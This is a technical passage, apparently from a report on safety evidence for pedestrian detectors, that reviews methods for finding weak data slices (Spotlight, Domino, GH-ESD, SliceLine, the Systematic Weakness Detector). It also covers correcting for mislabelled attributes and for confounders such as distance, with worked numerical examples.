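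The evidence on children is consistent across research detectors, but there is much less of it elsewhere. SMIRK's result shows that a detector can find a child reliably, at least when the child is one computer-generated figure on an empty road. For production cars, IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes a test in which a child dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight, while the tests in the dark use an adult dummy. Kidd and Spivey and AAA also used only adult dummies. None of these track tests used a child dummy in the dark, although research detectors missed most of the children in the night photographs.

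## Searching for weak subsets without naming dimensions in advance

Because Kidd and Spivey thought of putting reflective strips on a dummy, they discovered that two cars did not react to the strips. A test built around a list of properties can't reveal a weakness tied to a property missing from the list. Slice discovery methods instead start with a network's errors on a test set and look for groups of images where the errors are concentrated. A person or another program then works out what the images in each group have in common. Researchers developed the first of these methods for classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and later adapted the idea to object detectors.

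### Regions of high loss

Sorting the test data by how badly the network did, the obvious way to look for a pattern, can turn up mostly mislabelled examples. When d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022) tried this in *The Spotlight* with a network that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the top of the list consisted almost entirely of reviews with the wrong label, such as a rating of four or five stars for a CD that the customer called a waste of money. Their own method, Spotlight, found reviews in Spanish instead. The network had learned only from English sentences and consistently classified Spanish ones as negative.

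Spotlight found the Spanish reviews because it looks for a region instead of individual errors. It uses the network's last hidden layer, where inputs that the network treats as similar lie close together:

1. Run the network on the test set. For each input *i*, record its embedding *x*ᵢ and its loss ℓᵢ, a number that is large when the network confidently gives a wrong answer.
2. Place a ball with centre μ somewhere among the embeddings. Each input gets the weight *k*ᵢ = max(1 − τ‖*x*ᵢ − μ‖², 0), which is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. A larger τ makes the ball smaller.
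3. Adjust μ and τ to make the weighted average loss, (*k*₁ℓ₁ + … + *k*ₙℓₙ) / (*k*₁ + … + *k*ₙ), as high as possible, while keeping the total weight above a minimum *S*. The search begins with a ball around the whole test set and shrinks it gradually.
4. To find another weakness, reduce the losses of the inputs in the first ball and repeat the search.

Without the minimum *S*, the ball would shrink to the single worst input. d'Eon and colleagues found that balls holding 0.1% of the data were too selective to show a common theme, while those holding 10% included too many low-loss inputs. They settled on 2% for images. That would be too large for SMIRK's main weakness. Pedestrians touching the edge of the picture make up only 0.5% of its verification set, so about three quarters of a 2% ball would have to be other pedestrians. An engineer can try several sizes, but then has more groups of images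 to look through.

When applied to a network that predicts gender from photographs of faces, the method picked out side views, young children and faces in shadow, without using labels for age or lighting. The results for chest X-rays were less clear. d'Eon and colleagues recognised two groups, images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but because they had no training in radiology, they could not tell whether the other groups were meaningful.

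They also tested whether Spotlight could recover a known group of images. In a set of 3,000 images, they scrambled the labels of the 50 that showed one kind of object, such as one breed of dog. Over 600 runs, Spotlight typically reached an F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the group that a method finds with the share of its finds that belong to the group. A standard clustering algorithm sometimes did as well but often did much worse.

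Spotlight can only separate images that the tested network separates. If a detector represents nearby children and distant adults in almost the same way, the children don't form their own region in its embedding. d'Eon and colleagues warn that a biased representation can hide an important problem this way.

### An embedding from another network

Eyuboglu and colleagues built on the 2021 version of Spotlight but took the embedding from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to place each image close to text that describes it. Their three-step method, Domino, therefore needs nothing from the tested network except its outputs, and it can describe what it finds in words.

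First, CLIP turns every test image into an embedding *z*.

Second, a mixture model sorts the images into slices. Each slice *j* has a share *p*ⱼ of the data, a bell-shaped cloud in the embedding space, and typical frequencies for the true label *y* and the predicted label *ŷ*. How well an image fits the slice is the product

*p*ⱼ × P(*z* | *j*) × P(*y* | *j*)ᵞ × P(*ŷ* | *j*)ᵞ

For each image, the algorithm sums this product over all slices, and it adjusts the slices to make the test images together as probable as possible. The exponent γ sets the balance between appearance and errors. At γ = 0, the labels have no effect and the model groups images by appearance alone. As γ grows, the images within each slice become more uniform in their type of error, for example "pedestrian present, none predicted".

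Third, Domino averages the embeddings in a slice and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. For a slice of pedestrians at night, this should remove most of "pedestrian" and leave "night". Domino then describes the slice with whichever phrase, from a list of thousands, has the embedding that best matches the remainder.

Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how often this works on 1,235 test problems they built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known weak slice. They created the weaknesses by making a subclass rare in the training data, by making the correct label correlate with something irrelevant, or by adding wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the name of the slice or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type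 of weakness.

Most of the improvement may come from the change of embedding. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained real networks on photographs, CLIP's embeddings gave results nearly 15 points better than the tested network's own embeddings, but so did those of another large network trained without captions. D'Eon and colleagues also dispute the comparison with Spotlight, their own method. They could not reconcile it with their experience and suspect that an unsuitable setting made Spotlight perform worse.

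InfEmbed, a method by Wang and colleagues, groups errors by training influence. It gives every image a short vector, chosen so that the dot product of a training image's vector and a test image's vector approximates the training image's influence on the test image. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the test images by these vectors. In one version, the user sets a minimum group size and a maximum accuracy, and the algorithm keeps splitting the data until it finds groups that meet both criteria or the groups become too small. This fits a safety requirement better than asking for a fixed number of groups, such as 25, because nobody knows beforehand how many weaknesses there are. InfEmbed outperformed earlier methods on two benchmarks.

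### Hypotheses in words

Weak subsets are harder to find for detectors than for classifiers because one image can contain many objects. If a detector misses one of twelve people in a street photograph, an embedding of the whole photograph mostly reflects the street. Newer methods therefore examine individual objects and use vision-language models to describe possible weaknesses in words. Zhang and colleagues discuss two from 2025. VISLIX is an interactive tool in which experts explore clusters of object embeddings and a language model summarises each cluster. HiBug2 uses a vision-language model to tag every object, then searches for combinations of tags associated with errors. According to Zhang and colleagues, both still count errors by image.

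Their own method, GH-ESD, checks its written hypotheses against individual objects. It goes through four steps:

1. A language model receives a short description of the task and lists situations in which a detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night".
2. A vision-language model describes regions in a sample of the test images. The language model picks out properties that recur in these descriptions, such as whether a person or a car hides the object, and turns them into further hypotheses.
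3. A vision-language model receives an image, the coordinates of one object and one hypothesis, and answers yes or no. The matching score is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*), where *a* and *b* are the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no". If *a* exceeds *b* by 2, the result is 0.88. The model does this for correct detections as well as for errors.
4. The program keeps objects with a score above 0.5 and sorts them by score. It slides a window along the list and fits a line to the errors in each window. If the steepest line rises by more than 0.2 errors per unit of score, it accepts the hypothesis.

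The fourth step is easy to pass by chance if the windows are small. If a window holds five objects with scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector misses only the last, the fitted line has a slope of 20, a hundred times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring a rank correlation that is both strong and statistically significant. This worked slightly better, with an F1 score of 0.78 instead of 0.77, and remained stable when they corrected for multiple testing. This version is preferable for a safety case because an assessor can state its error rate.

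#### The GESD benchmark

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called GESD from about 12,000 everyday photographs, road scenes and pictures of faces. They ran four detectors and a segmentation network on these images and collected the errors. Three experienced researchers then defined 21 weak slices for detection and 21 for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects belonged to each slice.

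The main measure is precision at 10, the share of the ten best-matching objects in a found slice that belong to the slice the researchers defined. The table gives precision at 5, 10 and 20, averaged over the detection slices. FACTS is an older embedding-based method that Zhang and colleagues adapted to detection.

| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, adapted | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
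| HiBug2, with the same language model as GH-ESD | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

GH-ESD did better on missed objects (0.79) than on false detections (0.64). For segmentation it averaged 0.81 and matched 20 of the 21 slices, missing only surfboards lying on land. It produced 102 hypotheses, compared with HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. Of the 102, 74% corresponded to a real slice, compared with 36% for HiBug2. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether they corresponded, and it had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses.

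These numbers probably overstate how well the method would do on a new detector. For every object outside the defined slices, Zhang and colleagues replaced the networks' predictions with the correct answers, so the benchmark has none of the scattered errors that make real patterns hard to see. It also has no slice of missed pedestrians on a street, and the closest of its 21 detection slices is people inside cars.

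That slice also shows that precision at 10 doesn't measure whether a description is accurate. The hypothesis that matched the slice best was "out of focus person", and nine of its top ten objects were people in cars whom a detector had missed. GH-ESD scores 0.9 for this, but an engineer who read the description would collect blurred photographs instead of photographs of people in cars.

GH-ESD also relies heavily on hypotheses that a language model generates without seeing any data. Hypotheses from the first step alone reached a precision of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for the second step alone and 0.73 for both together. So the method still mostly names its dimensions in advance, although a program writes the list and makes it longer than most engineers would. Like an engineer's list, it may omit failures that nobody expected.

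### What people conclude from a slice

With Spotlight, and often with Domino, a person still has to look at a set of images and decide what is wrong with the network. Johnson and colleagues tested this step in the study of 15 computer science students, whose descriptions often fitted the images but were wrong about the network.

The network in the study recognised objects in everyday photographs, and the researchers chose five: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they obtained four groups of images from Domino, four from a similar clustering method called PlaneSpot, and four by sampling randomly from the network's errors. The random samples represented what a developer might do without a special tool. Three students described each of the 60 groups without knowing where it came from, which gave 180 descriptions.

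To check a description, the researchers had CLIP rank the photographs of that object by how well they matched it, then went through the ranking by hand and kept up to 40 that really did match. They could find at least 15 for 136 of the descriptions. With a 20-point gap in accuracy as the test, the results were:

- 73% correct for Domino
- 49% correct for PlaneSpot
- 35% correct for random errors

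Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, while PlaneSpot's was not. Each percentage comes from only about 40 to 50 descriptions, so the exact values are uncertain. Looking at Domino's slices still seems much better than looking at random errors, but it led to a false belief about the network more than a quarter of the time. The students rated the slices from both methods as easier to describe than the random groups, which could make a wrong description more convincing.

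The study leaves out the cases that matter most for safety. The researchers dropped 44 descriptions because too few photographs matched them, and a rare condition such as "pedestrian in a wheelchair" would often be dropped for the same reason. The students were also not experts in the subject of the photographs. A safety engineer might notice things about pedestrians that a student would not notice about giraffes, but could also have firmer expectations about what the problem is.

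### From a few images to the whole concept

The wrong descriptions probably come from the same selection effect as in the missed-giraffe example. Suppose a detector misses 5% of all pedestrians in a test set, and also 5% of the 400 who carry umbrellas. A search method returns those 20 missed people, and the engineer describes them as "people with umbrellas", although the detector found the other 380.

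Spotlight and Domino are both prone to this. Spotlight moves its ball to where the loss is highest. Domino groups images partly by the model's prediction, which favors putting the 20 missed people in one slice and the 380 detected ones in another.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose 40 of the 400 people hold their umbrella low enough to cover their face, and the detector misses 18 of these 40 but only 2 of the other 360. The engineer sees much the same images and writes the same description. The miss rate for people with umbrellas is still 5%, so the description would fail a check, and the engineer might drop the matter even though the detector misses 45% of people behind low umbrellas. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing users counter-evidence, images that fit the description but the network handled correctly. Seeing the detected umbrella carriers next to the missed ones would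 make the low umbrellas much easier to notice.

Any check of this kind requires finding every item in the test set that fits a description, and recorded metadata rarely covers what the engineer has in mind. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, looked at 20 popular evaluation projects for text data and found that almost all divided the data by existing labels or by simple computations such as text length. Their alternative, semantic data slicing, uses a language model to annotate the data. The user enters a criterion in a word or phrase. A program called SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question, can add worked examples, and asks the language model that question about every item in the data set.

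Their main example is a toxic-comment classifier that a developer suspects of treating comments about Muslims unfairly. A keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss a comment about people with religious ties to Saudi Arabia, but the language model includes it. The developer can then compare the classifier's error rate on the comments the language model selected with its error rate on the rest. Their examples are texts, but the third step of GH-ESD does much the same for objects in images. That step also covers correct detections, so its hypotheses are less prone to the umbrella problem than Domino's slices.

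An imperfect annotator can make a weakness look much smaller than it is, especially when the group is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs, and the detector misses 40% of them and 5% of everyone else. The annotator recognises 90 of the wheelchair users and wrongly labels 2% of the other pedestrians, or 198 people, as wheelchair users. The detector misses about 46 of the 288 people in the resulting slice, or 16%, which is far below the true 40%. Yang and colleagues argue that moderately accurate slices can be good enough to detect that a model underperforms, and this one is, since 16% is still well above 5%. But if a safety case states a miss rate for wheelchair users, people need to check the slice's members first, which would take an hour or two for 288 images.

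The annotator may also fail on the same images as the detector. A vision-language model that can't make out a person in dark clothes at night won't put that person in the slice, and the measured miss rate will be too low. Giving the annotator the true box, as GH-ESD does, reduces this problem because the model doesn't have to locate the person itself.

### A found slice as safety evidence

A group of images found by a search method becomes evidence of a systematic weakness only after someone has described what the images share and confirmed the weakness on all matching images and on new data. This confirmation is especially important when the method has tried thousands of groups. A confirmed weakness counts against the claim that the detector works throughout its operational design domain just as much as one that someone suspected from the start.

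A search that finds no weak slice is much less informative than one that does. d'Eon and colleagues note that Spotlight can show that a systematic error exists but cannot prove that a network has none, and Eyuboglu and colleagues worry that tools like Domino could give developers a false sense of security. Suppose an engineer thinks a detector is equally likely to have one serious weak slice or none, and Domino would find such a slice 36% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a search without results, the probability of a weak slice falls only from 50% to 39%. The 36% is Domino's success rate on artificial problems in other fields, so the figure for pedestrian detection could be higher or lower.

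Running several methods helps if they miss different weak subsets, and they probably do to some extent because they use different embeddings. But they all depend on the same test set. One hypothesis examined with GH-ESD was "cars occluded severely by trees", and Zhang and colleagues report that there were too few examples to confirm or reject it. A developer should record such a hypothesis in the safety case as untested.

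## Searching along dimensions named in advance

After Domino or Spotlight groups images, somebody has to work out what they have in common. A search can also start with named dimensions. Safety experts list the dimensions of the operational design domain that could affect detection, such as age, clothing and occlusion. A person or a program labels every object in the test set on each dimension, and an algorithm goes through the combinations and reports those with the highest error rates. Each resulting slice is defined by its description, so nobody has to interpret it. Each slice also includes the objects the network handled correctly, which avoids the selection effect behind the missed giraffes and umbrellas.

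The difficulty is the number of combinations. Nine yes-or-no attributes define 162 slices if each slice uses one or two attributes, but 19,682 if a slice can use any number of them.

### How SliceLine ranks slices

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, solve this problem for data in tables, with one row per object and one column per dimension. Their algorithm gives every slice a score:

score = α × (*e*ₛ / *e* − 1) − (1 − α) × (*n* / *s* − 1)

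Here *e* is the average error over all *n* objects in the test set, *e*ₛ is the average error in the slice, and *s* is the number of objects in the slice. The first term raises the score when the slice's average error is high, and the second lowers it when the slice is small. The weight α sets the balance between them. The whole test set scores 0, and SliceLine reports only slices with a higher score. By default, a slice must also contain at least 1% of the data and at least 32 objects.

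Sagadeeva and Boehm describe the reward for a high error rate and the penalty for small size as balanced at α = 0.5, but no slice can score above 0 at that setting. For example, a slice with 2% of the data can have at most 50 times the average error rate. It reaches that rate only if it contains every error, and the size penalty then exactly cancels the reward. Their experiments mostly use α = 0.95. At that setting, a slice with 10% of the data needs about 1.5 times the average error rate to be reported, and a slice with 1% needs 6.2 times. A slice with less than 5% of all errors cannot be reported, however high its error rate.

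These settings suit a developer who wants to raise the average, but they can mislead a safety engineer. In SMIRK's verification set, the detector's results for children score 1.7, although nearly all the missed children are too far away to matter. Pedestrians touching the edge of the picture score −3.5. They also make up only 0.5% of the images, which is below the minimum size. An engineer who wants to find such groups has to lower the minimum size and raise α, and will then get more slices that look bad only by chance.

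### Skipping most of the combinations

SliceLine can avoid checking every combination of conditions because adding a condition never makes a slice larger. Suppose the minimum slice size is 100 and a test set includes only 80 children. The algorithm can then skip "child at night", "child in dark clothes" and every other combination with "child", since they are also too small.

The number of errors in a slice can't grow as the slice gets narrower either. If the detector misses only ten people in bright clothes, no narrower group of them can contain more than ten misses. That is 2% of the total, too few for a positive score, so the algorithm drops that whole branch as well. The error *rate* can rise or fall as a slice gets narrower, so it can't be used this way. Instead, SliceLine calculates the highest score that any narrower slice could reach, given the sizes and error counts of the broader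 ones, and drops a branch if that score is no better than those it has already found.

One day of data from Criteo, an advertising company, contained 75.6 million distinct attribute values, but only 209 were common enough to meet the minimum size. SliceLine searched combinations of up to six conditions in 42 minutes on a cluster of computers. *Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates* (Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm, 2025) made repeated searches up to ten times faster by reusing earlier results when the data change.

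The shortcuts never discard a slice that belongs in the results, so SliceLine is certain to return the highest-scoring slices among those defined by no more than the chosen number of conditions. Its forerunner, Slice Finder, described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), gave no such guarantee. It also did not report a narrow slice if a broader one already qualified, so it could report "occluded" and omit a much worse "occluded child". But it guarded better against chance results by testing each slice for statistical significance. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely when slices are large and people inspect the results. For a safety case, it would be better to add the significance test, which takes little extra work.

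### Who writes the list, and who labels the images

Street photographs don't come as tables, so someone must choose the dimensions and then label the photographs along them. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues do both in their Systematic Weakness Detector. They base their dimensions on a published ontology of pedestrians for automated driving, and use gender, age, skin colour, clothing colour, blur and size. They add occlusion for one data set that already records it, and "construction worker" for another that shows many people working beside railway tracks.

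Other researchers let a language model write the list. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) ask a GPT model for attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, and show it pairs of images to find out what distinguishes them. Their search keeps slices with as few as ten images, and they report that it runs 510 times faster than checking every combination. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) includes a prompt for generating 15 to 25 risky slices for pedestrian detection in German cities at up to 60 km/h. Every slice must be recognisable from simple signals such as timestamps or image statistics, which keeps the list testable but favours slices such as "night" over ones such as "person in a wheelchair".

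Filling in the columns by hand would be too expensive for a large data set. The Systematic Weakness Detector fills them in with CLIP, which compares an image with a phrase for each attribute and picks the closest phrase. *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta Data Generation in AD Datasets* (Gannamaneni, 2023) had already tested this approach. CLIP labelled gender and age well in portraits of celebrities but did worse on pedestrians in street scenes, who may be poorly lit, partly hidden or in unusual poses.

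Newer models may label better than CLIP. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language models on recognising the conditions of an operational design domain without task-specific training. Labels can also be finer than yes or no. For example, Zhang and colleagues' list of attributes includes five levels of object visibility.

Another approach avoids the need for labels by generating images of each combination. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, 2023) does this with PromptAttack, which can test subgroups that are rare in real data. However, Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that generated images may differ from real ones in ways that affect the results.

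### Correcting for wrong labels

The Systematic Weakness Detector has five steps on driving data:

1. Cut each pedestrian out of the image, discard the small ones, and record whether the network missed each of the rest.
2. Let CLIP label every cut-out on every dimension.
3. For each attribute, have a person check 60 of the cut-outs that CLIP gave that label, to estimate how often the label is right.
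4. Use these estimates to correct the error rate of each slice.
5. Run SliceLine once with the uncorrected error rates and once with the corrected ones, and merge the two lists.

With so few dimensions and at most two conditions per slice, the search is small enough to skip SliceLine's pruning.

The correction in the fourth step matters because wrong labels dilute a weak slice with people who don't belong in it. Take one attribute, such as using a wheelchair, and define:

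- *x*, the true miss rate for people who have the attribute, and *y*, the true miss rate for people who don't
- *u*, the miss rate observed among people labelled "yes", and *v*, the miss rate among people labelled "no"
- *a*, the share of "yes" labels that are right, and *b*, the share of "no" labels that are right

The people labelled "yes" are a mixture of those who have the attribute and those who don't, and so are the people labelled "no":

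*u* = *ax* + (1 − *a*)*y*

*v* = (1 − *b*)*x* + *by*

These equations assume independence. The detector must miss wheelchair users equally often whether or not CLIP recognised the wheelchair, and the same must hold for everyone else. To eliminate *y*, multiply the first equation by *b* and the second by (1 − *a*), and subtract. This leaves *bu* − (1 − *a*)*v* = (*a* + *b* − 1)*x*, so

*x* = (*bu* − (1 − *a*)*v*) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

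The imaginary wheelchair users from the discussion of annotators make a good test. The annotator was right about 90 of the 288 people it labelled as wheelchair users, so *a* = 0.3125. Of the 9,712 "no" labels, 9,702 were right, so *b* = 0.999. The observed miss rates were *u* = 0.1594 and *v* = 0.0504. The formula gives

*x* = (0.999 × 0.1594 − 0.6875 × 0.0504) / 0.3115 = 0.40

which recovers the true 40% from an observed 16%.

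The value of *a* is uncertain because it comes from only 60 checks. Varying it by one standard error in either direction, about 6 percentage points, moves the corrected miss rate to between 34% and 48%. This effect grows as the labels get worse, because subtracting the two equations gives *x* − *y* = (*u* − *v*) / (*a* + *b* − 1). Worse labels make the divisor smaller, which magnifies both the observed gap and any error in it. If the divisor is close to zero, the labels carry almost no information about the attribute, and the detector discards the slice as invalid.

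The independence assumption is also doubtful. Suppose the detector still misses 40 of the 100 wheelchair users, but these include all ten whom the annotator overlooked, perhaps because they are in deep shadow. The formula then gives 33%, the miss rate among the 90 the annotator recognised, instead of the true 40%. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that independence did not always hold in their experiments. Their full formula has two extra terms to account for this, but the method leaves them out because estimating them takes too much human labelling.

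For pairs of attributes, they multiply the precisions of the single labels instead of checking new samples. This assumes that CLIP's errors on the two dimensions are independent, but CLIP could easily mislabel both the age and the clothing colour of a badly lit person.

The first test of the method used an artificial table of 200,000 rows, with nine yes-or-no attributes and about 30 weak slices among the 162. When more than 80% of the labels were right, the search found nearly the same slices as with perfect labels, even without correction. With poor labels, the uncorrected search found only a few of the weak slices, while the merged list found most of them and some false alarms. The simulated labelling errors were random, though, so this test could not show what happens when the labeller and the detector fail on the same people.

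### The classifier and the hats

A better test uses the classifier that was right 94% of the time overall but often failed on women in hats. The celebrity photographs come from a data set called CelebA, which includes human labels for 40 attributes. The table shows the seven slices that the Systematic Weakness Detector ranked highest, with the error rates based on CLIP's labels, the corrected rates, and the rates based on human labels.

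| Slice | CLIP's labels | Corrected | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, no glasses | 33% | 54% | 45% |
| Hat, no goatee | 33% | 53% | 46% |
| Hat, not bald | 32% | 51% | 44% |

For women in hats, the correction raises the estimate from 38% to 61%, closer to the true 69%. Over all seven slices, the average distance from the human-labelled rate falls from 16 to 10 percentage points. The correction also improves the ranking. Without it, the top slice was people with pale skin and hats, which the corrected search discards because CLIP labels pale skin so badly. Six of the seven slices in the table are the six worst according to the human labels.

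But the corrected rates are too high for six of the seven slices, whereas CLIP's labels made every slice look better than it was. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is better for safety than underestimating it. That is reasonable for deciding what to examine next, but less so for a figure in a safety case, which someone may use to compare two networks or to decide which data to buy.

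The seven slices also amount to one finding. Most people in hats are neither bald nor wearing a goatee, so these conditions add little to "hat". Chen and colleagues' HiBug2 drops a slice if the network does better on it than on a broader slice that contains it, which would remove some of this repetition.

### Pedestrians on roads and railways

Gannamaneni and colleagues then applied the method to three networks that detect or segment pedestrians. The RailSem19 data set consists of images taken from trains and trams, and the other two data sets show streets. The last column gives the estimated precision of the less reliable label in each slice.

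| Data set and network | Average error | Worst slice in the top five | Share of pedestrians | Corrected error | Least precise label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k, Faster R-CNN | 5.7% | Occluded, not blurry | 14.2% | 22.1% | Not blurry, 48% |
| Cityscapes, SETR | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 9.2% | 10.5% | Dark skin, 55% |
| RailSem19, Panoptic-FCN | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 8.1% | 100% | Young, 42% |

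These slices are large, and their corrected errors are far above average for the two street networks. The worst slice in BDD100k has almost four times the average error rate, and the worst in Cityscapes has seven times the average. If the numbers are right, the slice of occluded pedestrians in BDD100k accounts for more than half of all misses.

The top slices in BDD100k may not be right, however. All five include "not blurry", and CLIP was wrong about half the times it used that label. It is also strange that a detector would have more trouble with sharp images than with blurry ones. For this dimension, the divisor *a* + *b* − 1 is only 0.19, so the correction multiplies the observed gap by more than five. Going by the published figures, the detector's miss rates on cut-outs labelled sharp and blurry differed by only about 2 percentage points. With 60 checks per label, the divisor could easily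 be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.28, which would put the corrected gap between about 7 and 20 points. The occlusion labels came with the data set, so "occluded" is the more credible half of the worst slice.

The 100% figure for RailSem19 probably came from capping an impossible value, since the published difference from the average is 46 points, and adding that to the 64% average gives 110%. The slice "young" alone covers a quarter of the pedestrians and has a corrected error of 87%, which is less extreme but still relies on a label that is wrong more often than right.

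The Cityscapes result depends on only about 110 missed pedestrians, an average error of 1.5% over roughly 7,500. The slice "dark skin" has a corrected error of 5.9%, but an estimated 45% of the people CLIP labelled as dark-skinned were not. Some of them may have been in shadow. The Cityscapes and RailSem19 tests used the data sets' training images, so the average errors are probably lower than they would be on new images.

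None of RailSem19's top five slices included construction workers, whom SMIRK's anomaly check often rejected. This is little reassurance, because CLIP found only an estimated 55% of the construction workers.

#### What the tests leave out

Gannamaneni and colleagues give good reasons for removing small pedestrians: neither CLIP nor a person can reliably label someone who covers only a few pixels, detecting distant people is less urgent, and size would otherwise dominate every slice in the list. But the filter removes children sooner than adults, as does the 50-pixel minimum in Li and colleagues' audit. It also removes people who look small because something hides most of them. The results therefore don't cover several of the groups that other studies found hard to detect.

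The method also covers only missed objects. To study false detections in the same way, engineers would have to describe everything on a street that a detector might mistake for a person, which could be almost any object or part of one. The method therefore does not examine ghost braking, in which a system like SMIRK brakes for a person who isn't there.

### The comparison with Domino and Spotlight

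Gannamaneni and colleagues also ran three methods without predefined dimensions on the CelebA classifier. The third, SVM-FD, looks for a boundary between errors and correct answers in CLIP's embedding. The table shows each method's top slice. Overlap is the number of images that slice shares with one of the five worst human-labelled slices, divided by the number of images in either slice or both, so 1 means the two slices are identical.

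| Method | Images in top slice | Error rate | Overlap with the five worst slices | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 0.13 to 0.24 | Singers, bands, choreographers, authors |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 0.31 to 0.32 | None |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | 0.11 to 0.16 | Person wearing a hat |

Domino's top slice contained 64% of all the classifier's misses. Gannamaneni and colleagues take this as a sign that Domino had mostly collected errors, since one concept is unlikely to explain so many of a network's failures. Spotlight's slice contained a third of the misses, but the researchers could not tell from its images what set it apart. SVM-FD identified the hats but not their combination with gender.

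The comparison favours the paper's own method, the Systematic Weakness Detector, because it measures success by overlap with slices defined along the same nine dimensions that the detector searches. A method that found a real weakness outside those dimensions would get no credit. Domino may have found one. Its descriptions suggest musicians, and the classifier's training labels include classes such as "guitarist" that compete with "person". People in hats who aren't bald account for only about 38% of the misses, so most of the misses must have another explanation. None of the nine dimensions covers musical instruments or microphones, so searching along them could not have identified such a weakness.

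### Named slices in a safety argument

Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that slices along predefined dimensions are more useful for safety because they match the terms of the operational design domain, and more actionable because developers know which images to collect. The first point is stronger, because an assessor can compare a named slice directly with the claims in the safety case. "Collect more pictures of occluded pedestrians" is also a clearer instruction than "collect more pictures like these twenty", but whether the new pictures help depends on what causes the misses.

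The search is also informative when it finds nothing, because an engineer can still list every combination the program examined, with its number of pedestrians and miss rate, and repeat the same table for the next version of the network. A Domino search that finds nothing gives no such list. However, the table can't be more accurate than its labels, and engineers have to add the combinations that were too small to assess, since SliceLine drops these without reporting them.

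The list of dimensions will always omit something, and Gannamaneni and colleagues accept that other methods could find weaknesses theirs cannot. They suggest combining the two kinds of search once the other methods produce better descriptions of their slices. In the musicians example, an engineer who saw Domino's descriptions could add "holding an instrument or microphone" to the list, use CLIP to label all the photographs for it, and compare the error rate with and without the attribute.

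## Whether the named attribute causes the weakness

A search along named dimensions might find that a network does badly on "pedestrian type 9", one of the 26 computer-generated figures in the CARLA simulator. Pedestrians of this type may have been farther away than the others, or more often hidden, and any figure would have been hard to detect in their place. The result is therefore not enough to conclude that something about the figure itself, such as its clothes or build, causes the errors.

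The table shows how this can happen, with invented numbers of missed pedestrians:

| | Near | Far | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 26 | 40 of 800 (5%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| Type 9 | 10 of 200 (5%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |

At either distance, the network misses both types at the same rate. Type 9 still has almost three times the miss rate of type 26 overall, because 80% of its members are far away. Distance is a confounder because it affects the miss rate and differs between the two slices.

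Confounding can also hide a weakness. Suppose 90% of a third type are near, and the network misses 8% of the near ones and 60% of the far ones. It then misses 13% of them overall, about the same as for type 26, even though at each distance it is at least one and a half times as likely to miss the third type as type 26.

With one confounder, an engineer can split the table as above. But five attributes with five levels each make 3,125 cells, and a test set may contain only about a thousand pedestrians of each type, so most cells would be empty.

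### Matching on the other attributes

In their 2023 paper with the example of cats, dogs and cameras, which the journal *AI and Ethics* published in 2024, Gannamaneni and colleagues compare individual pedestrians instead of cells. Call the two slices *X* and *Y*, with *m* and *n* members, and let *P* be the network's performance on one object. The conventional difference between the slices is

Δ(conventional) = (*P*(*x*₁) + … + *P*(*x*ₘ)) / *m* − (*P*(*y*₁) + … + *P*(*y*ₙ)) / *n*

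The matched difference takes four steps:

1. Leave out the attribute under test and rescale all the others to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each object in the smaller slice, find its nearest neighbour in the larger one. The distance between two objects is the square root of the summed squared differences in their attributes. One object can be the nearest neighbour of several others.
3. Drop every pair whose distance exceeds a threshold τ, here 0.2.
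4. Average the differences in performance over the *k* pairs that remain:

Δ(matched) = ((*P*(*x*₁) − *P*(*y*₁)) + … + (*P*(*x*ₖ) − *P*(*y*ₖ))) / *k*

In this second formula, *x*₁ and *y*₁ are the two members of the first pair, and so on. In the invented example, the method would pair far pedestrians with far ones and near ones with near ones, so the 21-point gap would disappear. If the matched difference stays close to the conventional one, the attribute under test is more likely to be a cause.

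### Types 9 and 23

Gannamaneni and colleagues tried this on 7,394 images from CARLA, generated for the 2021 study that also tested pedestrians in different positions. They measured the IoU that a DeepLabv3+ segmentation network achieved on each of 24,424 pedestrians. They compared the two pedestrian types with the lowest average IoU, 9 and 23, to the four with the highest. They matched pedestrians on five attributes: distance from the car, the share of the body in view, the number of pixels, the area of the bounding box, and the position of its left edge.

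| Compared with | Type 9 trails by | After matching | Type 23 trails by | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 4 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Type 8 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
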